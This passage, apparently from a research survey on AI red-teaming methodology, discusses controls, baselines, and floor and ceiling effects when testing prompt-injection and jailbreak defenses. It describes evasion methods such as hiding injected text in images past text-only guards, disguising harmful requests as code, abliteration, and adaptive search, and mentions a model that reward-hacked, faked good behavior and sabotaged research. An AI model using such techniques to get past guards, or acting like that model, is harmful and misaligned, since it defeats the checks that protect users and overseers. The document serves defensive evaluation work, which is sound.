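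Suppose both kinds of model confess in 30% of their answers and don't in the other 70%. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for every answer, with or without a confession, so no number of answers would change the odds that the model is clean. With 100 answers from each model, though, a single comparison could have missed a difference of around 10 percentage points, so the attacks may have carried a little information, but not enough to rely on.

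Unlike with a closed channel, the attacks here reached the models and could affect what they wrote. A team that had tested only the flawed models might have seen some confessions, counted the positive control as a success and trusted the attacks. It would then have assumed that a model that didn't confess was clean. Only the clean controls revealed the mistake, so a red team that audits a model organism should also audit the same model without the planted flaw.

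Another test did distinguish the flawed models from the clean ones. Kane and colleagues briefly trained each model on blatant examples of the suspected behavior, letting only about 5% of its parameters change. All five flawed models picked up the behavior more readily than their controls. This difference disappears if too many parameters can change, and the models learn nothing if too few can. The method requires examples of the behavior in advance, and its error rates are still unknown.

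### Are planted flaws too unlike natural ones?

The main objection to model organisms is that planting a flaw can damage a model in ways that a natural flaw would not. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported that most of the model organisms it tested had less consistent preferences than the models they came from, and many were worse at following instructions. Some also leaked their training data. Of 18,584 texts written by AuditBench models trained on documents, 15.2% mentioned the fictional PRISM-4 or its maker. In a sample of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behavior as a known fact. An auditor could find the flaw in such a model by noticing the leak, but would have no such help with a natural flaw.

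*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. The researchers asked each model 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and counted how many incompatible positions it took, weighted by how often it took each one. A model that split evenly between two positions would score 2. Leading commercial models averaged 1.06, while the worst model organism scored about 2.5. A model trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. Another, trained to adopt Hitler's persona, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. An attack may work on such a model because the model is confused, which is another example of the transfer problem.

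Some replies to Arcadia Alignment's post dispute its evidence. One commenter, who appears to have worked on AuditBench, explained that the team had trained the Qwen versions without step-by-step reasoning, which probably accounts for the broken reasoning that Arcadia saw. The commenter added that the core results came from the Llama versions. Another commenter had a milder criticism of the models, calling them decent assistants whose planted quirks were more noticeable than an auditing test should allow.

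Another reply is that a test model doesn't have to be realistic if it is a harder case than a real one. *Three types of model organism* calls these worst-case models and includes password-locked models and AuditBench among them. A method that can uncover a flaw someone has hidden as well as possible should also uncover one that nobody has tried to hide. The logic is sound, but the premise that the test model is the harder case is doubtful for many current models. The leaks make AuditBench's document-trained models easier to audit, and in tests by Szablewski and colleagues, quirks mixed into a model's normal training were often harder to detect than quirks added afterward.

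An easy planted flaw still has some value. If an audit can't find a flaw that shows up in unrelated conversations, it will probably miss a subtler natural one.

Researchers are also trying to plant flaws with fewer side effects, but they disagree about how. Graham and colleagues found in a small trial that mixing ordinary data into the training restored two models' coherence. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data without another reason. In every comparison they ran, it made the model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original's. They recommend blending the model's weights back toward the original's instead.

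Flaws can also arise during training without anyone demonstrating them. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of one such case in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. A model learned to cheat on real coding exercises from the company's training program, and when it did, it also began to fake good behavior and sabotage research. The researchers had given the model hints about how to cheat, so the flaw wasn't entirely natural, but they had not trained it directly on the sabotage.

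Some baselines don't need a planted flaw. Kane and colleagues tried their training test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run computer code that it never ran. They had not found this habit with their own prompts, but other researchers had, using a very large automated search. When only 5% of the trainable parameters could change, the model's level of false claims was 64% of the level it reached with unrestricted training. For two bad habits that the same search had not found in the model, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. Using a natural flaw avoids the damage that planting causes, but somebody has to find the flaw first, and the "clean" behaviors used for comparison may be flaws that the search missed.

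## Separating the defense's effect from the model's own resistance

Suppose the shopping company puts a new guard in front of its agent, and the red team's planted paragraph succeeds in 4 of 200 attempts. The same paragraph succeeds in 120 of 200 attempts on an older model with no guard, so the planted text can reach the model and the attack can work. But the new guard may have made no difference, because the attack may have succeeded only 2% of the time on the company's own model before the guard was added. The company therefore can't conclude from these results that its guard cut the success rate from 60% to 2%.

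### Counting blocks and refusals separately

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, describe a cheap way to find out who did the refusing. When a guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request, so no request can count both as a block and as a refusal by the model. They counted blocks by searching the saved responses for the guard's exact message, and used a language model to judge which of the other responses were refusals. With $B$ blocks and $R$ refusals by the model, the guard's share is

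$$\text{guard's share} = \frac{B}{B+R}$$

WildGuard, a guard that reads only text, screened the input to two open models that accept images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used 100 harmful requests. Some attacks disguised the request as Python code for the model to complete or as a problem in formal logic.

| What the guard read | Blocks | Refusals by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
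| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

All three rows used the same guard, models and set of requests, so they would have the same labels in a typical results table. They aren't perfectly comparable, because the requests in the images were not disguised. This difference doesn't affect the zero, because the guard received the same placeholder whatever the image contained.

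The guard's share is not a measure of how many successful attacks it prevented. A block prevents one only if the model would otherwise have given way. If the guard blocks a fraction $b$ of the attacks, and a fraction $u$ of those would have succeeded without it, then

$$\text{reduction in ASR} = b \times u$$

WildGuard blocked 28% to 30% of the disguised requests, but the success rate fell by only 9 to 20 percentage points because many of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. The gap was larger when the requests arrived as plain text. WildGuard blocked all 100 of them, but the success rate fell by only 45 points for Pixtral and 5 points for InternVL3, because without a guard the models had complied with just 45% and 5% of these requests, respectively.

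A company knows what message its own guard returns when it blocks a request, but an outside red team may not. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hackett and Garraghan, who distinguished a guard's blocks from a model's refusals using status codes, response times and wording, with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is perfect). Without such a method, two systems can look alike for different reasons. Reco, a security company, reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores in its tests, although Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time. Many of the empty responses may have come from a classifier outside the model, but a blank reply doesn't prove that.

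### Why a text guard missed every image

The zero in the first row comes from a test of three guards. The researchers sent each harmful request once as ordinary text and once as an image of the same words, with only the placeholder "Answer the question shown in the image" in the text channel. They did the same with two sets of harmless requests, one ordinary and one chosen for sounding harmful. The table shows how many of each 100 requests the guards blocked.

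| Guard | Sent as | Harmful | Harmless but suspicious | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (text only) | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (text and images) | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

The text guards never received the images. Neither guard has an image input, and the test program removed the image before calling them. The results are consistent with this, since the guards gave the same verdict on all 300 images, and WildGuard blocked 78 of the suspicious requests as text but none as images. The results on harmful requests alone could also mean that the guards were bad at judging images, but then they would probably have blocked some harmless images by mistake. A guard that was very lenient with images could have produced the same zeros, so ruling out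 leniency requires checking the software as well as the verdicts.

The harmless requests are also needed to check whether GuardReasoner-VL, the guard that can read images, can tell harmless requests from harmful ones, because a guard that blocked everything would have scored at least as well on the harmful requests. It let through most ordinary requests, so it can make the distinction in some cases. But it also blocked about four in five of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, which would be a nuisance for customers with innocent questions about sensitive subjects.

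The total number of refusals doesn't show whether the guard or the model refused. When the harmful requests were sent as images, InternVL3 with GuardReasoner-VL refused all 100, and the guard produced 99 of those refusals. InternVL3 with WildGuard refused 91, but WildGuard produced none of them.

The shopping agent could have the same gap. If its guard screens the text of product pages but not the photos, an attacker can put the planted paragraph in a picture of a coffee machine. The agent may ignore the paragraph, and the company may wrongly credit the guard. The company would discover the mistake only after switching to a model that follows instructions in pictures.

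### Giving the defense the attacker's original words

The guard's 99% share comes from the testers' choice to give WildGuard the plain request, without the attacker's disguise. In real use, a guard receives only what the attacker sends. Attacks succeeded 1% of the time when WildGuard received the plain request, compared with 25% to 48% when it received the disguised version.

Zhang and colleagues measured the same distortion in ECSO, a defense for models that accept images. It works in three steps:

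1. The model answers the prompt as usual.
2. If the prompt includes an image, ECSO asks the model whether its own answer is harmful.
3. If the model answers yes, ECSO has it describe the image in words, and then answer the request again from that description without the image.

The prompts in ECSO's second and third steps quote the user's request. In real use they would quote the disguised request, because ECSO would have no other version. The researchers tested quoting the plain request and quoting the disguised one, and attached an irrelevant image to each attack so that ECSO would go past the first step. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with the request disguised as code, quoting the plain request cut the success rate by 63 points, from 68% to 5%. Quoting the disguised request cut it by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. These two results came from different days. When the researchers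 ran both versions together, quoting the disguised request cut the rate by 11 points, which was still not significant. Across seven combinations of model and disguise, quoting the disguised request produced clear drops of 15 to 27 points in three and no clear drop in the other four.

They had predicted that the plain request would help mainly in the second step, the harm check, by making a harmful answer easier to recognize. To test this, they supplied it to one prompt at a time on InternVL3 and Pixtral. It made no significant difference in the harm check. In the last prompt, where the model writes its new answer, it cut the code attack's success rate from 48% to 30% on InternVL3 and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral. The model refused more often because it was now answering an openly harmful request instead of a disguised one, not because ECSO had become better at recognizing attacks. This explanation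 rests on the code attack, since no single prompt made a significant difference with the formal-logic disguise.

Some defenses do not have this problem. SemanticSmooth paraphrases a prompt in several ways and chooses among the resulting answers by majority vote. On InternVL3, it cut the code attack's success rate from 57% to 2% or 3% regardless of which request it received, because it uses the plain request only to choose among answers the model has already written.

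It is unclear how often this error has affected published results. The researchers examined four other test programs and a widely used benchmark, and found no published figure that the error had inflated. However, the benchmark stores the plain request beside the attacker's version without marking which is which, so a programmer could easily pick the wrong one. A red team can avoid the error by saving the exact text that each component receives, much as it checks delivery to the model itself.

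### Floor effects

The image test had a different problem on a third model, Qwen3-VL-8B. With no guard, the model complied with only 3% of the harmful requests as text and 6% as images. This is a floor effect, meaning that the baseline rate is so close to zero ($u$ is tiny in the formula) that even a guard that blocks everything can barely change the success rate.

WildGuard blocked all 100 text requests, and the compliance rate fell from 3% to 0%. Treating the two runs as independent groups gives a p-value of about 0.25, so a difference this large would not be surprising even if the guard had no effect. With 100 requests per run, the unguarded model would have to comply at least six times for a perfect guard's effect to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

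The image results could have misled a tester in another way. With WildGuard in place, the attack success rate fell from 6% to 4%, but WildGuard blocked nothing and passed every request on unchanged, so the drop can only have come from variation between runs. The researchers couldn't tell from success rates on this model which guards read images, so they compared the number of blocks instead.

On Pixtral, the success rates were enough to separate the guards' effect from the model's own resistance. With no guard, Pixtral complied with 60% of the image requests. GuardReasoner-VL reduced that to 2%, while the two text guards left it at 59% and 61%.

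A baseline can also be low because it already includes a defense. When the researchers sent the code attack to Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's commercial service, a content filter returned empty responses to 82% to 93% of the prompts. The success rate was near zero even with no added defense, and they left these results out of their main comparison. A red team that tests through a commercial service may be unable to switch such a filter off.

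Each input channel also needs its own baseline without the defense. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a blank white image to harmless requests on sensitive subjects, with no defense in place. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of these requests without the image and 63% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate hardly changed. On harmful requests, the blank image lowered attack success by 5 to 18 percentage points. A team that compared an undefended text attack with a defended image attack could credit the defense with a drop caused by attaching an image.

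A third set of results shows why a low attack success rate has to be judged against a baseline. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, tested a simple prompt injection on three small open models, using 500 cases for each. They then repeated the test with a defense that trains a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. This defense produces no block messages to count, so its effect can be measured only by comparison with the undefended model.

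| Model | Undefended | Defended | Fewer successes, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 96.2% | 14.4% | 409 |
| Llama 3 | 25.8% | 0.8% | 125 |
| Mistral | 5.8% | 0% | 29 |

With the defense, Mistral has the best score, with no successful injections, but that score has the least evidence behind it. Mistral resisted 471 of the 500 injections without the defense, so only the other 29 test the defense's effect. The defense did lower the success rate, since all 29 successes are unlikely to have disappeared by chance. But on Llama 3, attacks succeeded about 3% as often with the defense as without it. If the same were true on Mistral, there would still be about a 40% chance of seeing no successes in those 29 cases.

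Llama 3's 0.8% is better evidence, because the defense had 129 successful attacks to stop. Qwen2's result is the most informative about whether the defense has any effect, even though its 14.4% looks worst. Qwen2 had almost no resistance of its own, and the defense still removed about 85% of the successes.

None of the three rates shows how the defense would perform against a better attack. When Chen and colleagues combined several injection techniques, the attack succeeded against the defended versions of Llama 3 in 39.4% of cases, Qwen2 in 25.2% and Mistral in 7%.

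### Ceiling effects

An attack can also be too strong to separate one defense from another. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, studied defenses for models with public weights, which anyone can download and alter. Their attacks included abliteration, the method Agnihotri and colleagues used to remove models' refusals, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on harmful examples. After each kind of attack, the *INSEP* researchers scored how fully a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, complied with harmful requests, from 0 (no harmful help) to 1 (full compliance).

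| Defense | After 100 steps of fine-tuning | After the worst abliteration attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| AMRA | 0.716 | 0.527 |
| RR | 0.705 | 0.286 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| LAT | 0.790 | 0.004 |

After fine-tuning, every defense scored within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four of the seven scored worse than it did. This is a ceiling effect, in which an attack is so strong that all the defenses fail about equally. The abliteration scores span a range of 0.83, which makes the defenses look easy to rank.

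That range is partly misleading because its top score belongs to the undefended model and its bottom score to LAT, which also refused every harmless request under this attack. Without those two, the range is still wide, at about 0.65. LAT's score shows that a defense can reach a low attack rate by making the model useless. On another model, Gemma-2-2B, AMRA reached a harm score of 0.007, but only 17% of its responses directly addressed the request. Testers therefore need to run harmless requests through the defended model as well.

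Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main comparison because it did not distinguish the defenses. That is reasonable for a ranking, but the result still matters to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because none of the seven defenses offered useful protection on this model against 100 steps of fine-tuning. A floor effect would have left the defenses' value unknown, but this ceiling effect is direct evidence that they fail against that attack. To find out which defense holds out longest, a team could weaken the attack, perhaps to 10 or 25 steps, until the scores differ.

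### System cards with and without safeguards

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the company's own safety tests, gives attack success rates with and without safeguards. In one test, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

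The protected agent withstood all 200 attempts 42.9% of the time, and the model without safeguards did so 21.4% of the time. If the safeguards never helped an attacker, about half of the protected agent's resistance came from the model itself. In a coding environment, the model withstood all 200 attempts without any safeguards, so finding no successful attacks with safeguards would not have been evidence that they helped.

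With newer models, attack success rates are close to zero on more of these tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a success rate of 0.68%, or 1 in 148, for attacks on the model as a browser agent without safeguards. Even a perfect safeguard could only have prevented that one success. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, the true rate on similar scenarios could be as high as 2.3%. A single rate of zero also doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the model.

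Some published results are broken down by attack route instead. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives a low failure rate for direct prompt injection and higher attack success through tools and outside content. This breakdown helps a company decide which channels to worry about, but it can't show whether a guard on those channels works.

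Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Running the same jailbreaks in those two fields on both versions would isolate the effect of the safeguards, provided that the jailbreaks sometimes work on Mythos.

When a model already resists nearly every attack without a guard, a company can still test the guard by counting how many attacks it blocks, or by putting it in front of a weaker model, as the tests on Pixtral did with GuardReasoner-VL. A drop in attack success from 60% to 2% on the weaker model would show that the guard could serve as a backup if the stronger model became vulnerable to the same attacks. It would not mean that the guard makes the stronger model much safer today, since few attacks succeed against that model anyway. The guard might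 also miss a new attack that gets past the stronger model.

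## Why an open channel does not make an attack strong enough

Suppose the shopping company's red team takes its planted paragraph from a public collection of prompt injections. With it, the team steals the order history from the undefended agent in 60 of 200 attempts and never from the defended one, and runs on clean pages produce no false alarms. The team can reasonably conclude that the defense stopped this paragraph. But the developers of the defense may have trained it on the same collection, in which case the paragraph was likely to fail. An attacker who writes a new paragraph with the defense in mind may still get the order history.

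As with masked gradients in image classifiers, the thefts from the undefended agent show that the channel was open (a high $v$), but not that an attempt is likely to succeed against a vulnerable model with this defense (a high $q$).

### Twelve defenses and a stronger search

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero, using either fixed sets of known attacks or weak automated searches that took no account of the defense. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts for a particular defense, and most of the 12 defenses gave way more than 90% of the time. They picked from four kinds of search:

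- Gradient search uses the model's internals to estimate which changes of wording would make the harmful answer more likely.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, which proposes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of past attempts and has a language model rewrite the promising ones, for up to 800 tries per scenario.
- Human red-teaming took the form of a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

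The table shows some results on scenarios from AgentDojo. It compares a fixed wording that comes with the benchmark and the evolutionary search.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed wording | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed wording | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

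Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. PIGuard is a guard trained to recognize injections. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs.

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed wording failed even without a defense, which is a floor effect. On Gemini, it succeeded in 30% of undefended scenarios, so it passed the positive control. MELON cut that rate to zero, which was a real effect, but the search still succeeded 89% of the time.

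Nasr and colleagues do not say whether the original evaluations included undefended models. Their own tests did include them, which makes the search results easier to interpret. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini but cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They conclude that prompt-based defenses add no robustness, which seems slightly too strong for that case. But they ran the search only once per scenario, and they expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

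They also left out defenses that lock in the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. These defenses suit only some tasks, but they block most of the chosen attacks automatically. The results therefore don't show that every defense fails.

A weak attack may need only a few changes to become a strong one. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites Schwinn and Geisler's re-test of Circuit Breakers, one of the 12 defenses. After they made three changes to an attack from the original evaluation, it succeeded every time on both released models.

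### Attempt rate and break rate

The fixed wording had one try at each scenario and the search had up to 800, so some of the gap in the table may come from the extra tries alone. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The same attack therefore has a success rate of 1% or 63%, depending on what the tester counts. The attempt rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The break rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attempt at scenario $j$ succeeds with probability $p_j$, then over $m$ scenarios with $k$ independent attempts each,

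$$\text{expected break rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_j)^k\right]$$

The share of attempts that succeed doesn't by itself determine the share of pages a red team will break. Suppose a team makes 100 attempts on each of 20 product pages, and 1% of all attempts succeed. If every attempt has the same 1% chance on every page, the team can expect to break about 63% of the pages. If attempts succeed 20% of the time on one page and never on the others, the team will break only that page, which is 5% of the total.

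Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they sent the same 100 harmful requests repeatedly to two Llama 2 chat models. They varied how randomly the models chose their words, and at most settings a single try succeeded about 20% of the time on average. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

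In a more extreme case, from the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the share of successful submissions against GPT-5 in a travel-booking scenario rounded to 0.0%, both with and without a guard. Yet contestants beat every challenge, so at least one of these submissions must have worked.

Averages can hide the break rate in ordinary safety reports too. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company's model refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across conversation turns and types of harm. If each conversation contained five such requests, the other 11.1% could all fall in 11.1% of the conversations or be spread over as many as 55.5% of them.

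A company that wants to know how often a randomly chosen attack will harm a customer needs the attempt rate. If it faces an attacker who can keep trying, it needs the break rate and the number of attempts on which that rate is based.

### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a model's standing instructions. An attacker model tried to extract them with ten attacks per round and rewrote its best attempts after each round. The researchers scored each leak from 0 to 1, mostly by how many secrets it contained.

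Without a defense, the model revealed everything almost at once. After 25 rounds, five defenses that relied at least partly on a model had all leaked something, but none had reached a score of 0.9. In longer runs, all five reached that score, the weakest after 39 rounds and the strongest after 277, or about 2,770 attacks. A team that stopped at 25 rounds would have had a working positive control but missed all five failures.

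The scores also stayed near zero for most of a run and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round, so a long flat stretch did not mean the attacker had run out of ideas. Nasr and colleagues found that their evolutionary search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries. On 29 scenarios that both the search and the contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants as a group succeeded in all.

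In the tests by Deep and colleagues, a filter that blocked any response containing text from the standing instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, alone or combined with other defenses. But the scorer also searched for exact text, so if the model had spelled a secret backward, the filter would probably have let it through and the scorer would have missed it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that a filter that resembles the judge can get a near-perfect score without being effective.

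Deep and colleagues, whose company sells the kind of testing they recommend, conclude that every defense that relied on the model eventually broke. That is true of the defenses they tested individually. When they combined all of these defenses without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but no leak scored above 0.10, which is too low to include a secret.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the effect of extra rounds in 945 contests between attacker and defender models over 21 scenarios. The attacker saw the responses to its earlier attempts, while the defender started afresh each round. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defender. Over 15 rounds, the range was 7.9% to 16.8%, and the rate was still rising when the contests ended. Their ICML 2026 abstract gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.

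These figures alone don't show that the attackers learned anything. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) scores only the last turn because counting a success on any of $N$ turns gives the attacker $N$ chances. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none of its 315 first rounds and in 7.9% of contests over 15 rounds. An independent 0.55% chance of success in each round would produce the same 7.9% over 15 rounds, with about an 18% chance of no successes in 315 first rounds. Chance and repeated attempts could therefore explain the whole increase.

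Jain and colleagues tested, in only three scenarios, whether attackers succeeded by learning or by luck. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same 15 tries but no memory won none. In those scenarios at least, most of the gain came from learning.

Extra rounds can also cause a ceiling effect, where success rates are too close to 100% to distinguish between models. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports that three models reached success rates between 98.3% and 99.5% by the fifth round of an adaptive attack. The study therefore also scored how severe the harm was.

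### Why success rates from different papers rarely match

Chouldechova and colleagues explain why comparisons of attack success rates often fail, even within one paper. The same problem can arise when a red team has no baseline of its own and borrows a published success rate for an undefended model.

One problem is that an attack may get too few tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that compared two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method that scored 89%, the researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising one, but they generated only one response per request for the other method. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to another Llama 2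 model, 50 times each. With the sampling randomness set high, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of that model, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but the jailbreak may have added little beyond repetition.

An attack's success also depends on whether the target remembers earlier attempts. In another control by Jain and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the target started fresh each round and in 31.5% when it could see the earlier rounds.

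The attackers' goals also differ between studies. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate the policy in only one case. If a susceptible baseline answers harmless questions like these, the team learns nothing about the attack.

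Changing the judge can even reverse which model looks more vulnerable. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. Using the same judge for both models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an attack succeeds 50% of the time on each of two models, and a judge classifies about 80% of the answers from each correctly. If the judge raises more false alarms on one model and misses more successes on the other, the measured success rates could be 60% and 46%.

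*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) found that automated judges overstated success rates by up to 213% compared with human judges. With an error that large, a true rate of 20% would appear as about 63%.

The contest results show that a comparison can mislead even when the scenario and model stay the same. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded with a guard called PromptGuard. The guard probably did not help the attackers. Contestants earned more for shorter texts, so anyone who found a working attack had a reason to submit many variations of it. A few successful contestants could therefore have raised the rate.

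### Why language models have no standard attack

*All you need to break LLMs* notes that jailbreak testing has no equivalent of AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks on image classifiers. Rando and colleagues give several reasons why automated search works less well on language models.

An attack on an image classifier can aim to increase the classifier's error, but no formula defines a harmful answer from a language model. Researchers often use a substitute, such as the probability that the answer begins with an agreeable phrase, but a model can begin that way and then write something useless. Gradients are also less useful for text, because they may point to a position between two words, and the nearest real word may not have the same effect.

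The space of possible attacks is also much larger, because a text attacker can write anything. Many of the best attacks use role-play, persuasion or a long conversation, and these are hard to find by changing one token at a time. Rando and colleagues describe such token-by-token searches as close to random.

Searches that use language models to write whole attacks avoid some of these problems but have others. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker model may refuse to write an attack, which is another reason a test may find no successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacker sometimes exploited the scoring instead of the defense. In one test it raised its score by repeating a string many times, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

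People still did better in that study, though the comparison favored them because hundreds could attempt the same scenario. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, not far above the search's 69%, and the search beat the other two. Attacker models have improved a great deal since 2025, so automated attacks are probably more competitive now.

*All you need to break LLMs* proposes an attack that could serve as a standard. The attack trains an attacker model on a judge's ratings of the target's answers, needs no access to the target's internals, and can be used against a model and its guard together. A shared attack would make results easier to compare, but developers could train their defenses against it. It would then have the same weakness as the paragraph from the public collection.

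### A control of matched difficulty

Success against an undefended agent shows that an attack can exploit an easy weakness. A control of matched difficulty would show that the attack can also find a weakness about as well hidden as one the defense might have left. The binarization test is meant to provide such a control for image classifiers by planting a weakness in the defended model.

A positive control needs the defense in place and a weakness that takes a realistic number of attempts to find. When the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, the median number of tries was 13 on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58 on undefended GPT-5 Mini and 110 on GPT-5 Mini with MELON. These medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke, so they understate the difficulty. A team with a budget of 50 tries would easily pass a control on undefended Gemini, but would miss more than half of the weaknesses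 that the full search found in GPT-5 Mini with MELON.

Blind repetition should rarely find the planted weakness. The team can check this by giving an attacker without memory the same number of tries, as Jain and colleagues did.

The team also has to search for new attacks on each target instead of replaying attacks that worked elsewhere. Jain and colleagues replayed the attacks from 62 successful contests. They worked again 67.2% of the time on the same model, but only 11.8% of the time on a different model. Attacks first found against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114 trials (5.3%), although live attackers had beaten GPT-5.4 in 9.5% of contests.

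Suppose the red team plants 20 weaknesses in copies of its defended agent and the search finds 18 of them. It then runs the same search on the real agent and finds nothing. If the agent had an even chance of being vulnerable before the search, and any real weakness is as easy to find as the planted ones, the probability that it is vulnerable falls to about 9%. If the search would find only 30% of real weaknesses, it falls only to 41%. This probability depends mostly on how closely the planted weaknesses match real ones in difficulty, which the team can't measure directly.

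Jain and colleagues partly addressed this problem when they built their scenarios. They tried strong attackers on weak defenders and weak attackers on strong defenders, then revised the scenarios until the pairings produced different results and attacks could succeed over several rounds. In a separate run on one open model, seven of the 21 scenarios had success rates above 70% and nine had rates below 20%, so a team could choose harder or easier ones.

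An attack that one model resists may succeed against another. When the attacker forged an instruction from an authority, the attack succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and against Claude Opus 4.6 in none. When the attacker tried to extract a password, the attack succeeded against Opus in 30 of 60 contests and against Gemini in 3. A team that used Gemini as its baseline and tested only forged authority would have a sound positive control and a correct result for Opus on that attack, but would miss Opus's vulnerability to password extraction.

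## When a susceptible baseline is required and what it must show

A red team with unlimited time could rerun its 200 failed attacks on several weaker models, on clean pages, with the guard switched off and against planted weaknesses of varying difficulty. Most teams can do only some of this, and an outside team may have no access to any weaker version of the agent. They need to know when they can do without a susceptible baseline. One could reasonably hold any of three views:

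- A failed attack is never evidence of robustness without a susceptible baseline.
- A team needs a baseline only if it claims that the defense stopped the attack, or that the agent would resist attacks in other settings.
- Other evidence that the channel works, such as logs, can take the baseline's place.

Published cases mostly favor tying the requirement to the claim. They also suggest that logs can settle more than a strict rule would allow.

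### Failed attacks without a baseline

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, comes closest to requiring a baseline every time. Kaur compares two rates. Let $q_1$ be the probability that an attack procedure draws harm out of a risky model, and $q_0$ the same probability for an acceptably safe one. After $n$ independent failures, the likelihood ratio in favor of the safe model is

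$$\left(\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}\right)^n$$

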